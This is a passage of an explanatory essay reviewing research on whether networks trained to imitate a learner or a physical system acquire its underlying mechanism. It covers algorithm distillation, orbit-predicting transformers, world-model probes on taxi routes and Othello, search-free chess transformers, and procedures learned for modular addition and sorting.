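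In a harder version, the agent has to find an invisible key and then an invisible door. The key and door can be in 81² = 6,561 combinations of positions, and the training records covered fewer than 2,000. The transformer came close to the best possible performance on combinations that were mostly new. It also improved in fewer steps than the algorithm it was trained to imitate, and Laskin and colleagues took this to mean that it had learned a more efficient algorithm.

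*Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper* offers a simpler explanation. The tasks in Dark Room differ only in the position of the goal, so a single rewarded episode reveals the whole solution. A transformer could do well by returning to where it last found a reward, or moving roughly at random if it has found none. This rule requires no general method of planning or exploration. It would also explain why expert records are a poor substitute, because the experts always reach the goal and the transformer never learns how to respond when no reward comes. The post presents this rule as a strong suspicion and does not examine the network.

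Fast improvement does not prove that a network has learned how to learn. Byrnes compares this to someone who watches a friend take 20 attempts to defeat a video game opponent, then copies the winning strategy and succeeds on the second attempt. The observer has learned how to defeat that opponent but not how to work out new strategies.

A derivation by Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, helps to show why the training objective permits this. If x is the record so far and M is one of the possible tasks, the ideal imitator chooses action a with probability

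P(a | x) = Σ P(M | x) × P(a | x, M), summed over all tasks M.

The imitator infers which task it is probably facing and then acts as the target would at that point in that task. In Dark Room, each visit to a square without a reward rules out one possible goal. The formula applies only to records that could have occurred in training, so it does not define what the imitator should do after a record that goes further than any of those.

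*Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025), which uses a recurrent design, repeats the usual justification that correct prediction "requires the model to approximate the policy improvement operator" of the target. But a model can also predict improvement without using the update rule, by recognising the task and the stage of learning and recalling what usually comes next. When a commenter offered the paper as a counterexample, Byrnes replied that none of the four learning curves in its opening figure shows the imitator doing better than the target behaviour already in its context.

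### Cutting the records short

Byrnes proposed a test to separate the two explanations. The experimenter stops the target well before it has finished improving, trains the imitator on the records up to that point, and runs it in the same environment. An imitator that has learned the update rule should keep improving and find strategies that are not in the records, while one that has learned only the solutions should level off near the best performance in the records.

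Laskin and colleagues trained their targets to convergence, so their main experiments cannot answer this question. Their closest test started the transformer with a record of mediocre play in Dark Room, and its play then improved until it was nearly optimal. However, the training records already included nearly optimal play.

Comparisons between an imitator and its target can be misleading if a graph leaves out part of the training data. A commenter pointed to *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents*, where an imitator scored far above its target over the 31 episodes shown. Byrnes suspected that the target had continued well beyond those episodes and improved. The commenter later agreed that this was likely, because one version of the imitator had trained on only every eighth episode, so its target must have played eight times as long.

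To be convincing, this test also needs a task in which better play depends on a series of discoveries, each building on the last, as in the Q-network example. Suppose the test instead uses Dark Room records that stop when the target reaches the goal in 30% of episodes. An imitator that has learned to return to rewarded squares could soon reach the goal almost every time. It would then outperform everything in its training records without having learned a general way to improve.

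### Imitating simpler learners

Some learning algorithms are much easier to imitate than a Q-network. In a bandit problem, the learner repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, whose average rewards are unknown. The upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm adds an uncertainty bonus to each arm's average reward so far and chooses the arm with the highest total. In a common version, the bonus is √(2 ln t / n), where t is the total number of choices so far and n is the number of times that arm was chosen. After 100 choices, an arm with an average of 0.6 over 50 tries scores about 1.03, while one with an average of 0.4 over five tries scores about 1.76, so the algorithm chooses the second arm over the first.

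Laskin and colleagues trained a transformer on records of UCB learning ten-armed bandit problems. The rewards favoured odd-numbered arms 95% of the time in training and even-numbered arms 95% of the time in the test. The transformer did nearly as well as UCB in both cases, while a network trained directly by reinforcement learning did well only on the training distribution. This is good evidence that the transformer had not simply memorised which arms gave the most reward, although a small share of the training tasks also favoured even arms.

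However, the result provides little evidence about Byrnes's example. UCB's entire state is one count and one average per arm, which a transformer can compute in parallel from the record because the order of past choices does not affect them. A Q-network's weights depend on a long chain of updates, and no comparable summary of its record is known.

Wu and colleagues also trained transformers to imitate three learning algorithms that choose their own actions, and report that the transformers learned to carry them out. They caution that comparing a network's choices with those of several candidate algorithms shows which candidate it most resembles, but not which algorithm it runs internally.

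Ma and colleagues tested whether recurrent memory helps. Their system keeps recent steps in full. When the space for these steps fills up, a second transformer compresses them into a fixed number of vectors and blends those with the previous memory. A trained gate sets how much of each part of the memory to replace. They trained the imitator on records in which UCB made 50 choices, went through 50 irrelevant steps with random actions and no reward, and then made 50 more choices on the same problem.

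With interruptions of 100 and 200 steps, the recurrent imitator still matched UCB. A transformer whose context held the whole training record did much worse than it had at 50 steps, and one with a short context forgot what it had learned and had to explore again. The recurrent design therefore generalised to remembering across longer interruptions, but the test does not show that it can keep learning for longer, because it still made only 100 choices in total. In the key-and-door task, Ma and colleagues report that the target's poor performance limited both their imitator and ordinary algorithm distillation.

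A commenter's informal experiment came closer to testing longer learning. An LSTM trained to imitate UCB for 50 choices kept learning successfully up to the 100th choice. This supports the idea that a recurrent network can learn a simple update rule, though UCB has little left to learn once it has tried each arm enough times.

*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, warns that if the tasks never change in the training records, an imitator may learn to keep relying on behaviour that once brought high rewards. If the records include changes in the task, it may learn to adapt to them.

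In-context learning of mathematical functions is limited in a similar way. Laskin and colleagues cite 2022 work by Garg and colleagues in which transformers learned linear regression from examples in the prompt. But Naim and Asher's straight-line models, described earlier, broke down beyond certain output values. Byrnes makes the same point in Bayesian terms. He argues that inference from a prompt can only choose among the hypotheses that training has made available, and he thinks a wholly new field of knowledge lies far outside them.

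### Networks that write weight changes

A network can also learn to change its own weights as it reads. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2023), in *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms*, built one from a layer that updates its weight matrix W after every input:

new W = W + β (v − Wk) kᵀ.

The layer uses its current weights to produce the key k, the new value v and the learning rate β. The layer currently returns Wk for that key, and the update moves this response towards v. If the key has length 1 and β is 0.1, the response moves a tenth of the way to v. Ordinary training sets only the starting matrix, which determines how the layer later changes itself.

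Irie and colleagues found that networks trained in the usual way to learn from examples in their input forgot an earlier task when they learned a new one. They therefore changed the training objective so that the network had to answer a question about task A after reading examples of A, then questions about both A and B after reading examples of B. The networks learned to retain old tasks. On a standard test in which groups of handwritten digits arrive one after another, they did better than hand-designed learning algorithms, without storing old examples. The networks had been trained on other image collections, so their way of learning carried over to new data.

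This result is evidence that training can find a useful update rule, at least on a small scale. But the network was trained to give correct answers and did not use records of another learner, so the result does not show that a network can acquire such a rule by imitation. The sequences were also very short compared with a million updates, and Irie and colleagues say their method needs to scale up further to compete with methods based on large pretrained models. Their network also blurs the distinction Byrnes's argument depends on, because its changing matrix can be described either as weights or as the state of a recurrent network.

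In another approach, a separate network generates weight changes for a language model. Doc-to-LoRA, which Sakana AI released in February 2026, produces a small adapter, a set of changes described by far fewer numbers than the weights it modifies. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the matrix's 16.8 million. Byrnes does not consider this continual learning in his sense, because he wants a system that can build up new knowledge without limit. A commenter suggested that larger adapters might have enough capacity.

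Another suggestion was to train such a network on the records of thousands of Q-networks, so that it would learn to imitate their weight updates and then repeatedly apply updates of its own. This system would not be frozen, so the argument about Breakout would not apply to it directly. But Byrnes also claims more broadly that no form of training can teach a network how to learn continually, and this system would test that claim.

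## Does accurate prediction show that the mechanism was learned?

An imitator that improves at Dark Room may have learned how its target learns, or only what the solutions look like. The same uncertainty applies when the target never changes, because we can't tell how a network works from its accuracy.

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses with the sun at one focus. These ellipses predict the planets' positions very well. Isaac Newton later explained them by a gravitational force, F = GMm/r², where M and m are the masses of the sun and planet, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also covers cases that Kepler's ellipses do not, such as planets that disturb one another's orbits.

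### Accurate orbits and false forces

Vafa and colleagues used the simulated planets mentioned at the start to test whether a transformer that could predict orbits, as Kepler did, would also learn the Newtonian laws that explain them. Their network had 109 million parameters and learned from 10 million sequences, each with up to ten planets. On new solar systems, its predicted positions had an R² above 0.9999. When it predicted one step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating each planet's last position.

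They then fine-tuned the network (continued its training on a small new dataset) to predict the force on each planet. For the planets of our solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the positions. The network predicted the force poorly at the other positions.

For a larger test, they fine-tuned the network on the sizes of the forces in thousands of simulated systems. They then ran symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on five random samples of its predictions. The search returned five different formulas, all wrong. One made the force depend only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass, and three of the five did not include distance. They also ran the search on predictions from a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, and the search recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

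Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, but a weaker conclusion seems safer. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned network and pool of test systems, so the network computed one function throughout. The five formulas show that no short formula in the search described that function well. This is evidence against the network having learned a single law of gravity, but it does not show that the network switches between laws.

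Another possible objection is that the network is tested on force, which positions alone don't reveal. A planet's acceleration, GM/r², is the force divided by the planet's mass, so that mass has almost no effect on its path. A network that sees only positions can therefore work out the acceleration but not the force. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this. For our own solar system, they scaled the forces in each sequence so that the largest was 1, which removes the planet's mass. In the larger test, they supplied two true forces from every test system. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where each body visibly moves the other, but the formula they recovered from that network was still wrong.

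### The inductive bias probe

The force test covers one quantity, but Vafa and colleagues also developed a general method, the inductive bias probe, to test whether a network has learned a particular world model. They define a world model as a set of states and a rule that assigns each input to one of those states. In a board game, for example, the input is the list of moves so far and the state is the arrangement of pieces.

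The probe examines how the network learns new tasks. A network that has learned the states should prefer functions that depend only on the state. To test this, the researcher gives each state a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tunes a copy of the network on a small set of labelled inputs. The researcher repeats this with many random labellings and compares the copies' predictions for other inputs. The probe produces two scores:

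R-IB = probability that two inputs in the same state get the same prediction

D-IB = probability that two inputs in different states get different predictions.

R-IB stands for the inductive bias towards respecting state, and D-IB for the inductive bias towards distinguishing state. Both are averages over the random labellings and over pairs of inputs.

Suppose an agent starts at the left end of a line of five positions and moves left (L) or right (R). The sequences R and RLR both end at position 2, while RR and RRLR both end at position 3. Suppose also that the random labels for the two positions take each of the four possible combinations once. The table shows how three networks would score if each learned its preferred function without error. The last two columns rescale the percentages so that a perfect network scores 1 in both.

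| What the predictions depend on | Same position, same prediction | Different positions, different predictions | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's position | 100% | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Whether the sequence has more than two moves | 50% | 25% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Which moves are legal | 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 |

Even the first network gives different predictions for the two positions only half the time, because half of the labellings give both the same label. The third network would never choose an illegal move, but it cannot distinguish the two positions at all, because the agent can move either way from both.

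For the orbits, Vafa and colleagues used a version of the probe designed for continuous quantities. They fine-tuned the network on 100 small datasets and compared its predictions with those of a model given the true masses, positions and velocities. The network often made similar predictions for very different states, and its predictions often differed even when the states were very similar.

### Merging states with the same legal moves

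Vafa and colleagues then trained five kinds of network to predict moves in two settings, a line of five positions and Othello, a two-player game played with pieces on an eight-by-eight board. Every network's top prediction was legal at least 99% of the time in Othello and almost always on the line, but the networks' probe scores were much worse. Mamba and Mamba-2 are recurrent state-space designs. The last row shows a transformer that had no training before the probe.

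| Network | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

On the line, the transformer scored lowest of the trained networks on both measures, which fits the view that recurrent networks have an advantage in tracking states. Training on millions of Othello games barely changed the transformer's R-IB and lowered its D-IB.

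D-IB likely drops because the networks tend to confuse different states that have the same legal moves. Vafa and colleagues found that the transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of different Othello boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves. All five networks showed a gap in the same direction on both tasks. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the current board, it often produced a wrong board with exactly the right legal moves.

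Training a network to predict the next move directly rewards learning which moves are legal, but only indirectly rewards distinguishing states that have the same legal moves. For example, positions 2 and 3 on the line allow the same next move, but only position 3 allows two moves to the left in a row. A transformer may not need to record this difference before the next move, because it can still work out the position afterward.

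The scores also depend on how many examples the researcher uses for fine-tuning. When Vafa and colleagues raised the number from 10 to 500, the Othello transformer's R-IB fell from 0.86 to 0.58, while its D-IB rose from 0.36 to 0.85. The trained transformer had evidently learned something useful about the board, because it reached 95.6% accuracy on a new task, deciding which player has more pieces, compared with 75.4% for a transformer that started from random weights. A low score on the probe therefore does not mean that a network lacks the state altogether.

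### Fitting an ellipse or computing a force

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the failure on orbits to choices in the network's design. The first is how Vafa and colleagues encoded positions. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token with its own random starting vector. The vectors for neighbouring bins therefore start out no more related than those for distant bins, and the network has to learn from examples which bins are close together.

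The trained network learned the bins' coordinates only roughly. The linear readout that best recovered a bin's coordinate from its vector had an R² of 0.86. Errors in position lead to errors in distance, and the force depends on distance. On a simpler task with one-dimensional waves, Liu and colleagues found that the unexplained share of the variation, 1 − R², was roughly proportional to the number of bins to the power 1.33 and inversely proportional to the amount of data to the power 1.15. At these rates, a network with 16 times as many bins needs about 25 times as much data to learn the coordinates equally well.

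A network can instead take the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that errors compound over a long stretch of an orbit, sending the predicted planet into the sun or far away from it. Bins limit this drift by rounding each prediction. Adding random noise to the positions during training also limits it, because the network learns to predict from imperfect inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, networks that used ordinary numbers were more accurate than the best networks with bins at every amount of data tested.

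Even with these changes, a network given the last 100 positions did not represent Newton's force well. Liu and colleagues looked for the force with linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to recover a quantity from a network's activations. A probe recovered the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. When the network was given only the last two positions, the R² was about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse.

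Two positions are enough to predict the next one if the network knows the force. Over a short time step Δ,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + Δ² × acceleration.

Suppose a planet is on a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where GM is 1, and Δ is 0.2. Its last two positions are (0.9801, −0.1987) and (1, 0), and the sun accelerates it by 1 unit to the left. The formula gives (0.9799, 0.1987) for the next position, and the exact position is (0.9801, 0.1987). Without the last term, the planet would continue in a straight line to (1.0199, 0.1987). A network that is given only two positions cannot fit an ellipse to a long history, so it has to use something like this formula.

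This result does not refute Vafa and colleagues. Liu and colleagues measured what probes could read from a network, not how it learned new tasks. Their data were also simpler, with one planet per sequence and a sun whose mass never changed, so a window of two positions was enough. If the sun's mass varies, two positions give the planet's velocity but not the strength of the pull, and the network needs at least a third position to calculate it. In Vafa and colleagues' data, the suns' masses ranged from half to five times that of our sun.

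Half of the original sequences also had six months between observations. A planet at 0.3 times the Earth's distance from a sun like ours completes an orbit in about 60 days, or about three orbits between observations. The formula above is useless over such a long step, but an ellipse still predicts the position. The original task therefore favored learning Kepler's method. An ellipse also describes these orbits exactly, so the exactness criterion of Rocha and colleagues does not determine which method the network should have learned.

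The reply is better evidence that someone has to supply the right bias. Liu and colleagues call their changes minimal, fairly, since none of them contains the inverse-square law. But they chose a window of two because they knew that in Newtonian mechanics the next state depends only on the current position and velocity. Someone who did not know this would probably have chosen the window by its prediction error. On this task, that favours the long window, and with it the ellipse, because the network with the long window predicted long stretches of an orbit more accurately.

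### Taxi routes through Manhattan

The orbit network predicted well without appearing to use the mechanism. Conversely, a network that navigates streets can make suspicious errors despite having a good map.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes through Manhattan. Each route consisted of an origin, a destination and a list of directions such as north or southwest. The training data did not include the map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained one network on shortest paths, another on shortest paths with random changes to the street lengths, and a third on random walks.

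All three almost always chose a legal next turn, and the first found the true shortest path for 97% of new pairs of places. But legal moves can be weak evidence that the mechanism was learned. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns and 1,000 rows and is played until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without looking at the board, still makes a legal move in over 99% of positions.

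Vafa and colleagues therefore also tested longer continuations. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, a network with a correct map should permit the same continuations after both. The network trained on shortest paths scored 0.10 on this compression test, where 1 is perfect, and the one trained on random walks scored 0.50. When they tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's routes, they had to add nonexistent flyovers and streets with impossible directions. A map drawn from true routes with random errors inserted at the network's error rate was much more accurate.

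They also forced the networks off their routes. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn. The table shows how often the networks still produced a valid route to the destination.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Trained on shortest paths | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
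| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

A single detour was probably enough to make the first network fail. An average training route had about 38 turns. If the test routes were about as long, a detour rate of 1% per turn would have left 68% of them with no detour, and the network completed 69%. A driver with a map would plan a new route. The network trained on random walks handled detours far better, because its training data included many more ways of reaching each intersection. But when Vafa and colleagues made each detour the legal turn to which the network assigned the lowest probability, its success rate dropped to 51% at a detour rate of 75% per turn.

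### A good map and a lost driver

Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks had not come close to recovering the street map. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of the random-walk network and reached a different conclusion about that network.

For each intersection, the researchers averaged the network's activations whenever the taxi was there and subtracted the average over all intersections. The resulting vectors identified the taxi's location with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. To test whether the network uses these vectors, they edited its activations mid-route. They chose pairs of intersections that were both one move from the same destination but needed different moves to reach it. While the taxi was at the first intersection, they subtracted that intersection's vector and added the second one's.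 If the network uses the vectors, it should choose the right move for the second intersection.

In 200 such tests, it did so 93% of the time, compared with 8% when the edit used random intersections and never without an edit. Other tests suggested that the network also represents the streets. After Beckmann and colleagues inserted an intersection's vector and gave the network a legal move, the vector that grew most belonged to the correct next intersection for 77% of the streets tested.

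The network also has a pattern of activity that encodes the direction of the destination. Removing this pattern barely affected whether the network's turns were legal, but severely reduced its ability to reach distant places. Making legal turns and heading towards a destination are therefore partly separate abilities in this network.

Beckmann and colleagues attribute most of the illegal turns to the network losing track of its location. It represents more than 4,500 intersections with vectors of only 1,600 numbers, and most of the variation between them lies in 244 dimensions, so the vectors overlap. The average angle between an intersection's vector and its nearest neighbour is 48 degrees, which means that a signal for the correct intersection typically also activates the neighbour at about two-thirds strength. When the destination is still far away on a long route, which rarely happens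 in the training data, the correct signal weakens and the signal for a wrong intersection can become stronger.

If this explanation is right, strengthening the correct signal should reduce the errors. Beckmann and colleagues added the vector for the true intersection after every move. This raised the share of routes with no illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%, eliminating about two-thirds of the failures. The repair helped less on a test with many detours, where success rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the compression score rose only from 0.52 to 0.69. Losing track of the location therefore accounts for much of the problem, but strengthening this signal does not solve all of it.

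The reanalysis also casts doubt on what the compression test measures. In all 146 pairs of routes that Beckmann and colleagues inspected, the activations showed the correct shared intersection after both routes, yet 94 of the pairs failed the test. Moving the destination farther away while keeping the same starting routes lowered the score from 0.98 to 0.17. The score seems to depend on how difficult the rest of the journey is, as well as on whether the network recognises that two routes lead to the same place.

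The original conclusion largely holds for the networks trained on shortest paths. In the first of them, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy, and editing the network's representation of its location usually failed to change the next move correctly. The network could still track direction, and it seems to have learned to head the right way without a reliable map. The training data explain most of the difference.

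The random-walk network also partly merges states with the same legal moves. Its vectors for such intersections are close together but not identical. Beckmann and colleagues argue that this is useful because a network that confuses two intersections with the same exits will still make a legal turn. In a smaller network whose training they followed, the legal moves became readable before the individual intersections did. A network that groups states by their legal moves may therefore still be learning to separate them.

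### Chess without search

A chess engine is harder to imitate, because most of its skill comes from computation that its output does not show. Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, examines many possible sequences of moves before choosing a move. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict Stockfish's evaluations without searching. They used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in positions from 10 million games, which gave 15.3 billion training examples. Their largest network, with 270 million parameters, runs one forward pass for each legal move and picks the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

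This network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the chess site Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles. Almost none of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data, so memorised positions cannot explain its strength.

The network is still clearly weaker than the version of Stockfish that labelled its training data. In a tournament between programs, the network was rated 2299 and that version of Stockfish 2711. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 412 points lower than an opponent can expect to score about 9% of the available points. Adding layers brought limited gains. In tests on small networks with equal parameter counts, puzzle accuracy rose from 79.5% with 8 layers to 81.3% with 16, then fell back to 79.5% with 32. Ruoss and colleagues leave open whether more scale would close the gap to Stockfish.

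Some of the known failures come from the training setup. The network receives only the current position, so it cannot detect when a position is about to occur for the third time, which makes the game a draw. It can also fail to finish a winning game because Ruoss and colleagues gave every forced win the same label, a 100% chance of winning. The labels don't distinguish a win in three moves from a win in five, so the network may switch between winning plans without completing any. Their playing program uses Stockfish to work around this. If the five best moves all have a predicted chance of winning above 99% and Stockfish's evaluations agree, the program plays whichever of them Stockfish rates highest. The network's rating therefore depends partly on Stockfish, the program it was trained to imitate.

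Other failures may be more direct evidence that the network does not search. A chess master who looked at some of its games noticed occasional tactical mistakes. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that other programs punish these more reliably than people do, which might partly explain why the network's Lichess rating was about 600 points lower against programs than against people. They also point out that people often resign in lost positions, and that the two groups' ratings may be on different scales.

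In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) tested a similar network on unusual positions. They trained it to name Stockfish's best move directly, and removed all positions with extra pieces, such as a third queen, from the training data. The table shows how often the network's move was legal and how often it matched Stockfish's best move.

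| Positions | Legal | Stockfish's best move |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with unusual sets of pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Up to 15 knights and 4 rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network's knowledge of how the pieces move clearly went beyond familiar positions. Every illegal move in the unusual puzzles involved a pinned piece, which cannot move because it protects its own king from attack, and the network handled most pins correctly. Its ability to choose good moves transferred less well. The figure for Chess960 partly reflects the number of reasonable opening moves, since the network's choice was among Stockfish's top three 52% of the time. But the network also played whole games worse in Chess960, where it ranked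 between Stockfish's skill levels 0 and 1 (out of 20), compared with between levels 2 and 3 in ordinary chess.

The decline was much smaller against players on Lichess, where the network was rated 1550 in ordinary chess and 1571 in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on familiar patterns and openings, so shuffling the pieces hurts them too. Stockfish searches the same way from any starting position. These results fit a network that has learned how the pieces move and how to judge familiar positions well, but not the search that produced its training labels. They do not rule out that the network looks a few moves ahead internally, because none of these tests examined its activations.

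### Reading a state and changing it

Many claims that a network has learned a mechanism rest on decoding, in which a researcher fits a probe to recover some state of the target from the network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but the network may not use it.

The force in the orbit experiments illustrates the problem. Rearranging the formula for the next position gives

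acceleration ≈ (next position − 2 × current position + previous position) / Δ².

Each component of the acceleration is therefore approximately a weighted sum of three positions. If a linear probe can read the prediction and the last two positions from a network's activations, it can also recover the acceleration, even if the network never computed the acceleration to make its prediction. The high scores that Liu and colleagues report for the force with a short window are consistent with a Newtonian method but do not prove that the network uses one.

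Decoding can also find the wrong direction in a network's activations. Beckmann and colleagues trained probes on the taxi network that identified the current intersection with 98% accuracy at best. But when they edited the network along the directions that such probes use, at most 59% of the edits had the intended effect, compared with 93% for edits using the averaged vectors. In the original study, a probe of the shortest-path network identified the current intersection 91% of the time, even though that network could not recover from detours.

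An intervention gives stronger evidence because it tests whether changing the supposed state changes the output as the mechanism requires. For the orbits, a researcher could alter the activations that seem to encode the force and check whether the predicted position shifts by Δ² times the change in acceleration. Altering the activations that seem to encode the ellipse's dimensions would similarly test the Kepler explanation. These edits need controls, such as random changes of the same size, because large changes to a network can affect its output for many reasons.

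Even a successful intervention shows only that the network uses an internal state under the conditions tested. The taxi network used its map but still failed on long routes. To find out how widely a mechanism applies, researchers also need transfer tests, which use inputs or tasks where rival mechanisms give different answers. The inductive bias probe is one such test, but a network may fail it because fine-tuning on a few examples didn't reuse what the network had already learned.

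It would be easy to tell the two orbit methods apart without fine-tuning. Suppose a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 receives a sudden push that raises its speed by 20%. It then follows an ellipse whose farthest point is about 2.6 units from the sun. Both orbits lie within the range of shapes that Liu and colleagues used for training, but no training sequence switches from one to the other. A network that computes the force from two positions should predict correctly again as soon as both positions come after the push. A network that fits one ellipse to the last 100 positions should make errors for much longer, because no single ellipse fits positions from both before and after the push.

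## What comes from the target and what from the starting weights

The networks that represented an ellipse and those that represented a force received different numbers of past positions. But networks with the same architecture and training examples can also learn different procedures. In that case, the target determines their answers on the training distribution, but the random seed affects what they do elsewhere.

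### One hundred copies of a language model

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies began with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top. On new sentence pairs from the same collection, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time.

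The researchers then tested the copies on sentence pairs that expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. It fails on "the doctor visited the lawyer", which does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, where guessing would score 50%, the copies scored from 0% to 66%. Their ordinary scores differed by at most 1.2 points, which gave no reason to expect such a wide range.

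According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later work by Juneja and colleagues found that the copies that did relatively well and those that failed lie in separate basins. A basin is a region of weight settings with low training error, and the error is higher between basins. Training that has settled in one basin is therefore unlikely to move to the other.

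### Two ways to add on a clock

It is hard to say exactly which procedure each copy of BERT learned. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) chose a task where they could identify the procedure. They trained small transformers to add whole numbers modulo 59. Hours on a clock face add the same way modulo 12, so 8 + 6 = 2.

The networks that Zhong and colleagues analysed in detail place the numbers around a circle. Some then add the angles, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock procedure. For example, to add 8 and 6 on a 12-hour clock, add their angles of 240 and 180 degrees to get 420. Subtracting a full turn leaves 60 degrees, the position of 2.

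Others follow the Pizza procedure, which finds the point halfway between the two numbers. The midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2, and so does the midpoint of 12 and 4. The midpoint of 7 and 9 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. All three pairs add up to 4 modulo 12, so the line through the centre and the midpoint identifies the sum.

If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers on the circle, the two procedures give a candidate answer c these scores:

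Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor in the Pizza score falls to zero when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, the centre of the clock, although their sums differ. A network can compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a Pizza network to one circle, its accuracy was 32.8%. With three circles it was 91.4%, and the complete network made no errors.

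The choice between the procedures depended mainly on the architecture. The Clock procedure has to multiply its inputs, which attention can do, while the Pizza procedure needs only absolute values, which ReLU units compute easily. When Zhong and colleagues gradually weakened attention by making its weights more equal, the networks switched fairly sharply from Clock to Pizza, and wider networks switched sooner. But only about a third of the one-layer networks arranged their numbers in circles. The rest used other procedures that the study did not fully explain.

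*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders under several divisors. Whether two networks have learned the same procedure therefore depends partly on how detailed the description is. Comparing accuracy does not help here, because both procedures get all 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible inputs right.

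### Two ways to sort

In sorting, the choice of procedure does affect the answers. For *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on lists of 16 different numbers. Each layer had one attention head, so it ran a single attention operation, and the networks received no position labels. A single layer is enough to find the next larger number in the list, which the network has to do after writing each number. The runs used the same training lists in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. All the networks the researchers compared learned to sort 16 numbers perfectly.

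Gatmiry and colleagues switched off the second attention layer in trained networks to see which layers the networks relied on. Some networks still sorted every list, while others got almost every list wrong, with hardly any in between. Switching off the first attention layer made all of them fail. The researchers call networks that can sort without the second attention layer single-stage, and those that need it two-stage. Only the two-stage networks sorted much longer lists almost perfectly.

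The explanation starts with the gaps between neighbouring numbers in a sorted list. If the list contains K different numbers drawn at random from 1 to N, the average gap is (N + 1)/(K + 1), and the share of gaps equal to 1 is K/N. The table gives both values for N = 256.

| Numbers in the list | Average gap | Gaps equal to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.1 | 6.25% |
| 64 | 4.0 | 25% |
| 128 | 2.0 | 50% |
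| 256 | 1 | 100% |

When a network is trained on lists of 16 numbers, some of the lists contain numbers that differ by 1, but almost none have many numbers packed closely together. A training run covers about 246 million lists, and the chance that all 16 numbers in a list are consecutive is about 1 in 4 × 10²². A network can therefore reach almost zero training error without being able to sort such a list.

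Two-stage networks can sort a shuffled run of 16 consecutive numbers, but single-stage networks cannot, even though they saw lists of that length in training. This test separates the effect of small gaps between numbers from the effect of list length, and suggests that single-stage networks fail on long lists because the numbers are close together.

A single-stage network spreads its attention over several candidates for the next number. Gatmiry and colleagues suspect that later parts of the network then pick the right one from this mixture. At the training length, about 3.6 numbers receive a noticeable share of the attention, compared with about 1.5 in each layer of a two-stage network. On lists eight times as long, the first-layer count is 8.7 for the single-stage network and 3.1 for the two-stage network.

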